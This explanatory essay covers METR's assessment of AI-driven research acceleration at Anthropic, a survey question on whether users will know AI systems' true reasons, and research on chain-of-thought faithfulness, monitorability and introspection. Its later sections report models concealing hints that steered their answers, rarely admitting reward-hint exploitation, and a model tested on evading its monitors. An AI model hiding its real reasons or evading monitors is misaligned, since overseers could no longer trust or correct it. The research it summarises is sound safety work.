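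There were only eight experts, so replacing one could have changed the median a lot. METR calls the results suggestive and notes that people disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in one year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when asked to suppose that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold. Experts generally took such a speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the economy, while superforecasters pointed to physical and technical obstacles and to human intervention.

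### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR obtained much better evidence in 2026. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The headline finding was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. METR based this partly on the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

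speed-up = points gained per year after October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR's main estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was 1.9, equivalent to a company going from gaining 10 points a year to gaining 19. METR did not measure how much new science Anthropic's researchers produced or how useful its models were to customers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also worked from the company's scores and records rather than testing the unreleased models itself.

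| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in the models' scores, but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9, which would mean Anthropic is making almost three years of its former progress every year. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

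The lower figure of 1.4, also reported in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), may be a better guide to the field as a whole. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow or understated by its scores. In either case, part of the doubling would be Anthropic catching up. Epoch's public index also supports the lower figure, since it showed no further speed-up by September 2026.

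However, outsiders can't see the most recent models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put its speed-up at 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models the company hadn't released. The blogger Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI) that the public models alone could fit a single jump in spring 2026 followed by a return to the old pace. He thinks that explanation fails when the internal models are included.

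The acceleration was larger than some well-informed people had forecast. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who has long studied automated AI research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration. Greenblatt's range is within what METR considers possible, so the evidence counts against his forecast but doesn't refute it.

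### Anthropic's own estimate in August

Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported a smaller effect. It wrote in its August risk report that AI had boosted research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

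The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", which seems fair. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

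The August and November findings therefore conflict less than their headlines do. Anthropic said it had not established a doubling, and METR, which had data on newer models, judged a doubling likely. METR's team wasn't unanimous, and neither organisation could rule out the other's answer.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can speed up for many reasons, such as hiring good people or buying more computers. METR is confident that Anthropic's speed-up didn't come from faster growth in the computing used for training. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

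The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace had doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would therefore have made development about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers had no consensus on AI's share, so this figure is even rougher than the doubling.

Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR gave these polls very little weight. It had already criticised Anthropic's staff surveys in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, citing a small sample, leading framing and one missing answer that the company had counted as a "no".

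People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

Even if the estimate of a twelvefold gain for individuals is accurate, the gain for the company could be modest. Suppose half the time in a project is spent writing code and analysing results, and the other half waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. If AI makes the first half 12 times faster, the project takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of its former time, so it runs 1.8 times as fast. Researchers also use the time they save to try weaker ideas. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set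 up, and now try far more of them.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, reasons from the amount of code instead. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He argues that standard economic models then imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided each line was as good as before. In a simple model, if code contributes a share *s* to research output and everything else stays fixed, eight times as much code multiplies output by

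8^s

This equals 2 when *s* is one-third and 1.5 when *s* is one-fifth. The result depends heavily on how much code contributes and on the quality of the extra lines, and language models tend to write long programs. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. His estimate also covers individual researchers, so it doesn't independently confirm that the whole company's pace doubled.

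### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on removed material. It acknowledged that much of that material had several plausible interpretations and that readers would have to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal.

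Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and helped other companies go faster. This is a serious argument, because if AI progress is dangerously fast, explaining how to accelerate it could make matters worse. But outsiders still can't judge the removed evidence, and the same reasoning would justify withholding more as the danger grew.

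Critics also question METR's independence, since the company decides how much access METR gets. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic offered a job during the project to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it, and METR has since changed its policy so that staff in that position must withdraw. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no payment from those companies, but they give it free use of their models.

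It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would have preferred to find that its models were improving faster. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), note that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome that finding. But the finding also suggests that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold, and it strengthens the case for regulating the company.

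If Anthropic let an outside team repeat the analysis, that team could reduce the doubt without publishing any secrets. Evidence from other companies would help too, and OpenAI published some later in November. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. OpenAI released richer data than METR had been able to, and many of its employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. So heavy use of AI in research doesn't guarantee a doubling. Either Anthropic gets more from its models than OpenAI does, or part of Anthropic's measured speed-up has another cause.

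### A faster pace and a feedback loop

Even if Anthropic has doubled its pace, this might be a single step up. An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising because each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose one unit of progress takes 12 months and every later unit takes *k* times as long as the one before. When *k* is less than 1, the time for any number of units never exceeds

12 / (1 − k) months

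With *k* at 0.8, the total time approaches a limit of 60 months, and progress within that time grows without bound unless something outside the model stops it. With *k* at 1, every unit takes 12 months. If a company's time per unit falls from 12 months to six and then stays there, its pace has doubled once, but this is not an explosion.

METR compared two periods, so it measured a change in speed but not whether the speed would keep rising. It saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham had introduced a paper in METR's *Notes* that models whether the feedback could sustain itself. The answer depends largely on whether new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better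 at finding them.

ESPAI's argument can't be tested yet, because it applies only once AI does nearly all research and development. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assisted people, though they saw early signs of more independent work. But AI has apparently begun to speed up its own development well before it does nearly all the work, which ESPAI's wording doesn't cover.

The pilot study's forecasts are closer to being tested, but METR's doubling can't be compared directly with their threefold speed-up, because the pilot used effective compute and a 2018–2024 baseline, while the November report used benchmark scores and a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch's index was already rising almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so a doubling from the later baseline may be a larger increase when measured from the earlier one. The pilot's event also requires two full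 years of progress before 2029, so the last period that could qualify begins in January 2027.

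## The survey question on knowing an AI system's true reasons

In 2023, the ESPAI organisers added a question about whether people will understand how AI systems reach their decisions, which forecasts of AI capabilities don't address. They explained that reasoning nobody can interpret might hide anything from unjust bias to a capable system actively pursuing harm.

The organisers asked whether it would be "possible for users to know the true reasons" behind a given choice made by a typical state-of-the-art AI system in 2028. They defined "true reasons" to mean that the system "correctly explains its internal decision-making process in a way humans can understand", and added that the decision itself need not be correct. A system that turns down a reliable borrower for a bad reason therefore meets the definition if it reports that reason accurately.

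### The answers for 2028

About a third of the 2023 respondents, 912 people, answered this question. Grace and colleagues give the full distribution, which adds up to 101% because of rounding.

| Answer | Probability it stands for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 5% |

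The median answer was "unlikely", and only 20% gave better than even odds. If the answers were spread evenly within each range, the median would be about 31%. Using the midpoint of each range gives a rough average:

(26 × 5 + 35 × 25 + 20 × 50 + 15 × 75 + 5 × 95) / 101 ≈ 36%

So the group as a whole gave it about one chance in three.

Some press coverage made the researchers sound far more certain than they were. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported that only 5% believed leading models would truthfully explain their reasoning by 2028. That figure matches the share who answered "very likely" and leaves out the 15% who answered "likely". By the same standard, only 26% believed that the models would *not* explain their reasoning truthfully, and the other 70% believed neither.

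AI Impacts' online summary of the survey gives the share who answered "very unlikely" as 5%. The figure should almost certainly be 26%, because the summary's five shares add up to only 80%. Anyone relying on the summary would think that as many researchers were confident of success as of failure, when about five times as many were confident of failure.

### The question about 2043

In the same survey, between 649 and 667 people judged how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer for the trait "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions" was an even chance (40–60%).

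This is a much easier condition to meet. It allows 15 more years, and one trustworthy system would be enough, while the 2028 question is about typical systems. If typical systems could explain themselves correctly in 2028, at least some would almost certainly be able to in 2043. Someone who gave 31% for 2028 and 50% for 2043 would therefore think that, if typical systems fail in 2028, the chance of any leading system succeeding by 2043 is only

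(50 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 28%

If the 2043 figure were 40% or 60%, the result would be 13% or 42%, respectively. The two medians may come from different people, so the result may not describe any one respondent's view. But it suggests that researchers thought the problem was hard, not just that it would take more than five years.

Respondents were much more confident that AI would be good at talking. Grace and colleagues report that 81.4% thought it likely or very likely that some systems in 2043 would talk like a human expert on most topics, and 69.1% thought it likely or very likely that some would frequently surprise people. A system that talks like an expert can give a convincing reason for almost any decision, which makes false explanations harder to spot.

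Portfolio's account of the December 2024 wave gives no result for either question, so it is unclear whether researchers had changed their minds by then. It does report that the median probability of AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, but researchers could become more worried about that without losing confidence in AI's explanations.

### Explaining moves in a game

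One older ESPAI task also concerns explanations, and the date first forecast for it has arrived. The organisers asked when AI would be able to take any computer game that a machine plays well and tell a layman why the machine moved as it did. The explanation has to be one that "feels concise and complete" to that person.

| Wave | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2026 (10.2 years) |
| 2022 | Later than the 2023 date |
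| 2023 | By 2033 |

As with most tasks, the two later dates appear only in a chart, but this wasn't one of the six tasks that respondents put more than ten years away in 2023. The chart's order shows that its date moved earlier between the two later waves, by more than most other tasks' dates.

AI has probably met this task as worded. A leading laboratory could connect a game-playing program to a language model and train the model on laymen's ratings of its explanations. Those ratings would measure how the explanation feels, which is what the task requires. The main doubt is over the word "any", because nobody has demonstrated this across all the games that machines play well.

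But an explanation can feel complete and still be false. Suppose a chess program gives up a bishop, and a language model explains that the sacrifice opens a line of attack on the king. A layman may find this satisfying, but the program chose the move because its search through many thousands of positions gave that move the highest score. The attack on the king may have had little to do with it. The game task therefore provides almost no evidence about whether users will know a system's true reasons in 2028.

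### What the 2028 wording requires

"Typical" rules out a single exceptional model. A company might build one that explains its decisions unusually well, but that wouldn't count if its rivals' models, or even its own best-selling one, didn't. "State-of-the-art" rules out simple systems. For example, some banks score borrowers by adding up points for income, debts and missed payments, and anyone with the scoring sheet can see exactly why an applicant failed. People could do that long before 2023, so it can't be what the organisers were asking about.

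The word "users" matters because a company's own researchers can examine a model's internal computations, while most customers see only its output. If only those researchers could know a system's reasons in 2028, the answer would be no. But the question is only whether knowing is "possible" for users, so a checking tool available to every customer would be enough, even if hardly anyone used it.

"Know" is the hardest word to interpret, because the definition of "true reasons" doesn't cover it. Normally, a person who believes something true by luck doesn't know it. If a system's explanations are correct half the time and users can't tell which half, a user who believes a correct one has only been lucky. An anonymous commenter on *For typical SOTA AI systems in 2028, will it be possible*, an online poll that reuses the survey's wording, goes further and says that knowing the true reasons implies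 having techniques that reliably decode what happens inside the model. On this view, people who have to take the AI's word for its reasons don't understand the system they built, even if it understands itself.

That goes beyond what the question requires, since people often know things without understanding the mechanism. A driver can know that the fuel is low from a gauge that has proved reliable. In the same way, users could know a system's reasons from its own account, without seeing the model's internals, if independent tests had shown that such accounts were nearly always right.

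The organisers don't say how much a system has to include to have "correctly explained" itself. A full record of a large model's calculations would be correct, but no person could follow it. Any explanation "in a way humans can understand" has to leave out nearly everything, so it can only be correct in the sense that it includes the factors that made a difference to the output. The organisers also don't say which humans have to understand it. They had tested their new questions in interviews with computer-science graduate students and others, but a loan officer may be unable to follow an explanation that such a student finds easy.

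The answers may therefore be spread out partly because respondents read the question differently. Two researchers who expect the same AI systems in 2028 could answer "likely" and "very unlikely" if one thought a correct explanation was enough and the other thought users had to be able to check it.

### A loan refusal

In an invented example, Greta asks a bank for a loan. Hugo, a loan officer, gives her file to a leading language model. The model recommends refusal, and its stated reason is that her existing debts are too high for her income. Repayments take 45% of her income, so the explanation sounds reasonable. Hugo, not Greta, is the user, so the survey question is about what he can know.

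In one version of the story, the explanation is plausible but false, and the model actually recommended refusing Greta because of where she lives. It would still recommend refusal if the 45% in her file were changed to 20%, but it would recommend approval if her postcode were changed instead.

In another version, the explanation is causally correct. Lowering the 45% to 20% would turn the refusal into an approval, and changing the postcode would make no difference. But Hugo can't change the file and run the model again. He has only the sentence he would have read in the first version, so he can't tell whether it's true.

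Now suppose the bank's software lets Hugo check the explanation himself by editing the file and rerunning the model. He lowers the debt figure and gets an approval, then restores it, changes the postcode and gets a refusal.

| Version of the story | Does the AI correctly explain? | Does Hugo know the true reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but false | No | No |
| Correct, but he can't check it | Yes | Only if he has other good grounds for trust |
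| Correct, and he has checked it | Yes | Yes |

In practice, checking is harder than doing Hugo's two reruns. A language model can give different answers to the same file, so he might need to run each version 20 times and compare how often it refuses. And if Greta had also missed several payments, either her debts or the missed payments might have been enough for a refusal. Changing only the debt figure would then have no effect, and Hugo would wrongly conclude that her debts had played no part. He would have to change both facts together as well as one at a time.

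### Two tests for 2028

Whoever decides the outcome in 2028 should publish their rule for deciding it before the results are known. Otherwise people could choose the reading of the question that suits their view of AI. A lenient and a strict test would cover the main disagreement, which is whether a correct explanation is enough.

Both tests could use the standard versions of the best models available to ordinary customers from five leading companies on 1 July 2028. "Typical" would mean at least three of the five pass. Each model would make 200 everyday decisions, such as recommending a loan, shortlisting a job applicant or choosing between two repairs, and explain each one in plain language.

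In the lenient test, independent testers would check the explanations by changing the stated reasons, separately and together, and rerunning each decision several times. They would also change facts that the explanation hadn't mentioned, including some, such as a postcode, that there might be a motive to leave out. An explanation would pass if the stated reasons had caused the decision, no important reason was missing, and readers without technical training could say in their own words what it meant. The model would need to pass on 180 of the 200 decisions. A model whose explanations were really right only 80% of the time would reach that score by luck less than once in a thousand attempts.

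The strict test would also require users to recognize true explanations. Testers would replace half of the explanations with false ones that fitted the facts equally well, and users like Hugo would have to say which were true. They could use any tool the company offered to all its customers, but none reserved for its staff. Guessing would get about 50% right, and passing would require 90%. This would test whether users could know the system's reasons, because someone who can't tell a true explanation from an equally plausible false one doesn't know which is real.

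Neither test would show every step inside the model, since two models can respond to the same changes in a file but work differently inside. To test those steps, researchers would have to read the model's internals, which they can so far do only in part. Even the lenient test is hard to pass, because experiments have repeatedly found that models' explanations leave out something that changed their answers.

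If most models passed both tests, the answer to the survey question would be yes, and if most failed the lenient test, it would be no. If most passed the lenient test but most failed the strict one, the strict result should decide. The organisers defined "true reasons" but not "know", so "know" should keep its ordinary meaning, and a user who can't tell true explanations from false ones doesn't know the true reasons in that sense. Still, anyone scoring the survey should publish both results, because some respondents probably had the lenient reading in mind.

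With an average forecast of about 36%, the Brier score would be 0.13 if the answer is no and 0.41 if it is yes. In the difficult case, the choice of test would therefore affect the researchers' score more than any plausible error in estimating their average forecast.

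## Whether models report their own reasoning correctly

In October 2023, anyone who wanted to know why a chatbot had given an answer had to ask it and trust its explanation. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 began to arrive about a year later. They write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and some products let users read that text or a summary of it. Hugo, the loan officer, could now read a page of reasoning about Greta's debts instead of a single sentence.

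That page could still be wrong about why the model refused her. Companies train reasoning models mainly to reach correct answers, so the text has to help the model reach them, but it doesn't have to record accurately what decided the answer. Many researchers treat it as an accurate record anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

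A chain of thought is faithful if its stated reasons match what produced the answer. Nobody can yet compare the text with everything a large model computes, so researchers introduce one cause themselves and check whether the text mentions it.

### The hint experiment

Suppose a researcher asks a model a chemistry question with four options, and it answers B. The researcher asks again in a new conversation, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model now answers D, the professor's opinion probably caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt is different. The researcher then reads the model's chain of thought, which counts as faithful if it mentions the professor and relies on that opinion, and unfaithful if it contains only chemical arguments for D.

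faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

When a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint is only probably the cause, because models don't always give the same answer twice. If 9% of a model's answers change when the question is repeated without a hint, and the changes spread evenly over the other three options, 3% will land on the hinted option by chance. If the model switches to that option 20% of the time when given the hint, 3 in every 20 switches would have happened anyway, and the model's written reasoning is correct not to mention the hint in those cases. Careful studies subtract them.

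Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they gave models worked examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, and generally justified it with arguments about the question that didn't mention the pattern. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if the answer changes with a feature the written reasoning never mentions, that reasoning can't be the only way the question affects the answer.

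*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), applied the test to reasoning models by planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than the reasoning that acknowledged it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Further training on correct answers raised the rates modestly before the gains levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for a reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

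Chen and colleagues' main figures come from only two reasoning models. A model can also copy a letter from a hint without working anything out or writing about the hint, so these rates may be weak evidence about tasks that require long reasoning.

### How much the rates depend on the method

Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer, and in 69.7% of these the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate, but the kind of hint made a large difference.

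| What the hint claimed | Switches that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from a stolen key | 79.4% |

Models were most likely to report the hints that involved breaking rules, which a safety team would most want to know about. They were least likely to report pressure to agree with an expert or with their own earlier answer, which is common in ordinary conversation.

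Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, whose rate was 74.8% in Young's and 39% in Anthropic's. Young worded the hints more explicitly, and the company serving R1 may have updated it between the studies. The grading probably mattered too. For Young's main figures, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each text depended on the hint. A second method, in which certain keywords counted as proof and other models judged only the remaining texts, gave a rate of 94.8% for R1. The two methods also produced different rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh of 12 models under the first and top under the second.

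A later replication, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, used Redwood Research's automated research software to test 30 models, including several from mid-2026. It couldn't reproduce the original R1 figures either. R1's texts looked far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, but the result came close to theirs when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same texts. There is no answer key to show which judge is right, so a single percentage from any of these studies deserves little trust. Comparisons between models under the same judge are somewhat safer, though Young's rankings show that they can change too.

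The replication also checked a claim from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model. Anthropic had written that recent Claude models rarely used planted hints, which made the test uninformative. All ten Claude models in the replication still followed some hints. For example, Sonnet 4.5 chose a wrong answer marked with a small black square on 24% of the questions where this was possible.

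OpenAI's models had become less open about using hints. GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, while the newest GPT-5.6 models followed many wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. But the judge could see only summaries of the GPT models' reasoning, which might have left out mentions of hints that were in the full text. The human author designed the experiments, left the software to run them, and was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

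All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap was an artefact, because a correct hint counts only if the model got the question wrong without it, and models sometimes solve such questions on a second try without needing the hint. After the author removed every question that a model had solved unaided in any of five attempts, the gap fell to 19 points. If the remaining gap is real, Young's rates probably overstate how often models acknowledge cues in everyday use, because all of Young's hints were wrong, while most cues in ordinary prompts are right.

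### Incomplete explanations

An explanation can leave out a cause and still be accurate about the causes it gives. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts such incomplete explanations as false. They first reproduced the usual result, finding that in three small open models, at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers did not mention the hint.

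They then tested the explanations that had failed the hint test in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the text had contributed to the answer, even if it was incomplete. In another, they altered the model's parameters so that it "unlearned" a single reasoning step, and checked the answer again. In some models, more than half of the explanations passed one of these tests.

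They also gave each model many attempts at the same question and counted how often at least one explanation mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached close to 90% within 16 attempts, while the two other models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly raised the rate for hints hidden in metadata or marked with squares.

The 90% is less impressive than it looks. If every question were equally likely to produce a mention, a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would reach about 90% in 16 attempts:

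1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

Someone who reads one explanation from that model will miss the hint about seven times in eight. Zaman and Srivastava are right that researchers shouldn't call every explanation that omits the hint a fabrication, but distinguishing omission from fabrication doesn't help users much. If the model refused Greta because of both her debts and her postcode, and its explanation mentions only the debts, Hugo still doesn't know that her postcode played a part.

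*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a subtler way for a hint to leave no trace, by influencing a series of small choices as the model reasons, such as which option to examine first or when to stop checking. Each step looks sensible by itself, and the written reasoning does lead to the answer. The post argues that such nudges could cause some harmful behaviour but couldn't support a complicated scheme, because the model would have to work the scheme out in writing.

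### When a model needs its written reasoning

METR tested that idea by giving models clues that took some effort to use, on questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that use, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) therefore recommends thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad. Few people can multiply two five-digit numbers without writing down the intermediate results, and those results show how they did it even if they didn't write them as an explanation.

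On a hard enough task, the text a reasoning model writes becomes a necessary part of its computation, according to the summary of earlier work in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). A monitor can then read the plan the model had to write down, which is the best reason for optimism about reasoning models.

Monitorability is how well someone who reads the chain of thought can detect the behaviour they care about. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A text that omits half of the reasons for a decision but mentions a plan to cheat is unfaithful, yet it lets a monitor catch the cheating. In July 2025 a large group of researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere called monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues,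 2025). It is fragile because companies could lose it by accident, either by changing what they reward during training in a way that makes the text less informative, or by adopting a new design that lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Training can also make a model's reasoning a better guide to its behaviour. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), researchers trained a small open model on 800 questions with planted cues, at a computing cost of about $6. A monitor's score for judging the model from its reasoning rose from 0.47 to 0.82, where the maximum is 1. This result comes from a single run on one kind of question. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports broader gains. After training that didn't target any particular behaviour, monitors predicted models' behaviour better on three safety benchmarks.

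Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, and took this as good news for monitoring. But on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly released, reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade its monitors. In other tests, Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. OpenAI said that it took the trend seriously and that the results reinforced the need for ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

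Lower monitorability still matters when a model behaves better, because companies need monitoring most when their other tests have missed something. But a decline from one model to the next could reverse, and tests in which models act under instruction don't show how often the problem would arise in normal use.

Some outside experts worried more about later models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run computation through the same layers repeatedly. The experts feared that rivals would copy this design and take it further, until no person could follow a model's reasoning, though they didn't necessarily blame it for making Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher at OpenAI, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for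 monitorability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper.

### What users see

Monitors inside a company can read the full chain of thought, but most users can't. According to *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, the newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested show only a summary. Anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read its full chain of thought, but most leading commercial products no longer show theirs. The 2023 survey asked about typical state-of-the-art systems, so the summaries matter more to its outcome than the open models do.

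A true reason can also be lost when the chain of thought is summarized. If the chain of thought mentions the professor but the summary leaves that out, the user can't tell that the professor was ever mentioned. Outsiders can't check how often this happens, because they would need both texts.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. Young searched the chain of thought and final answer of each response for words connected with the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with such words in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. A keyword search is too crude for the exact percentages to matter. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and nobody had asked for the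 source. The effect on the reader is the same either way.

### Asking a model about its internal state

A user can ask a model what is happening inside it instead of reading what it writes while it works. People don't reliably report their own reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably weren't the causes.

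Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested such reports against a known fact in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in 2025. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it responded to a request about one word, such as "bread". He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented bread. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its processing, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before writing the word, and then name the concept correctly.

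Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's commercial models never reported detecting one, so their actual false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The 20% is a best case because Lindsey first searched for the injection layer and strength that worked best. When he simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the injection.

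In another experiment, closer to the survey's question about reasons, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model normally replied that the word was an accident, but if he had also injected the pattern for bread beforehand, it replied that the word was intended. Its reply apparently depended on its earlier internal state, as a truthful report of an intention must, but this also means that tampering with that state can produce a false report.

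Other groups have since tried concept injection on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 27B, and *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Model | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% noticed and named | 0 in 100 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% noticed, 4.6% also named | 0% |
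| Gemma 3 27B with refusals disabled | 63.8% noticed, 24.1% also named | 7.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.3% noticed, or 39.9% with an added document | 0.6 points higher with the document |

The document given to Qwen argued that AI introspection is possible. Both large increases suggest that the models had detected more than they reported, perhaps because companies train them to deny having inner states. The final stages of training also seem to create the ability to detect injections, since before them Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one.

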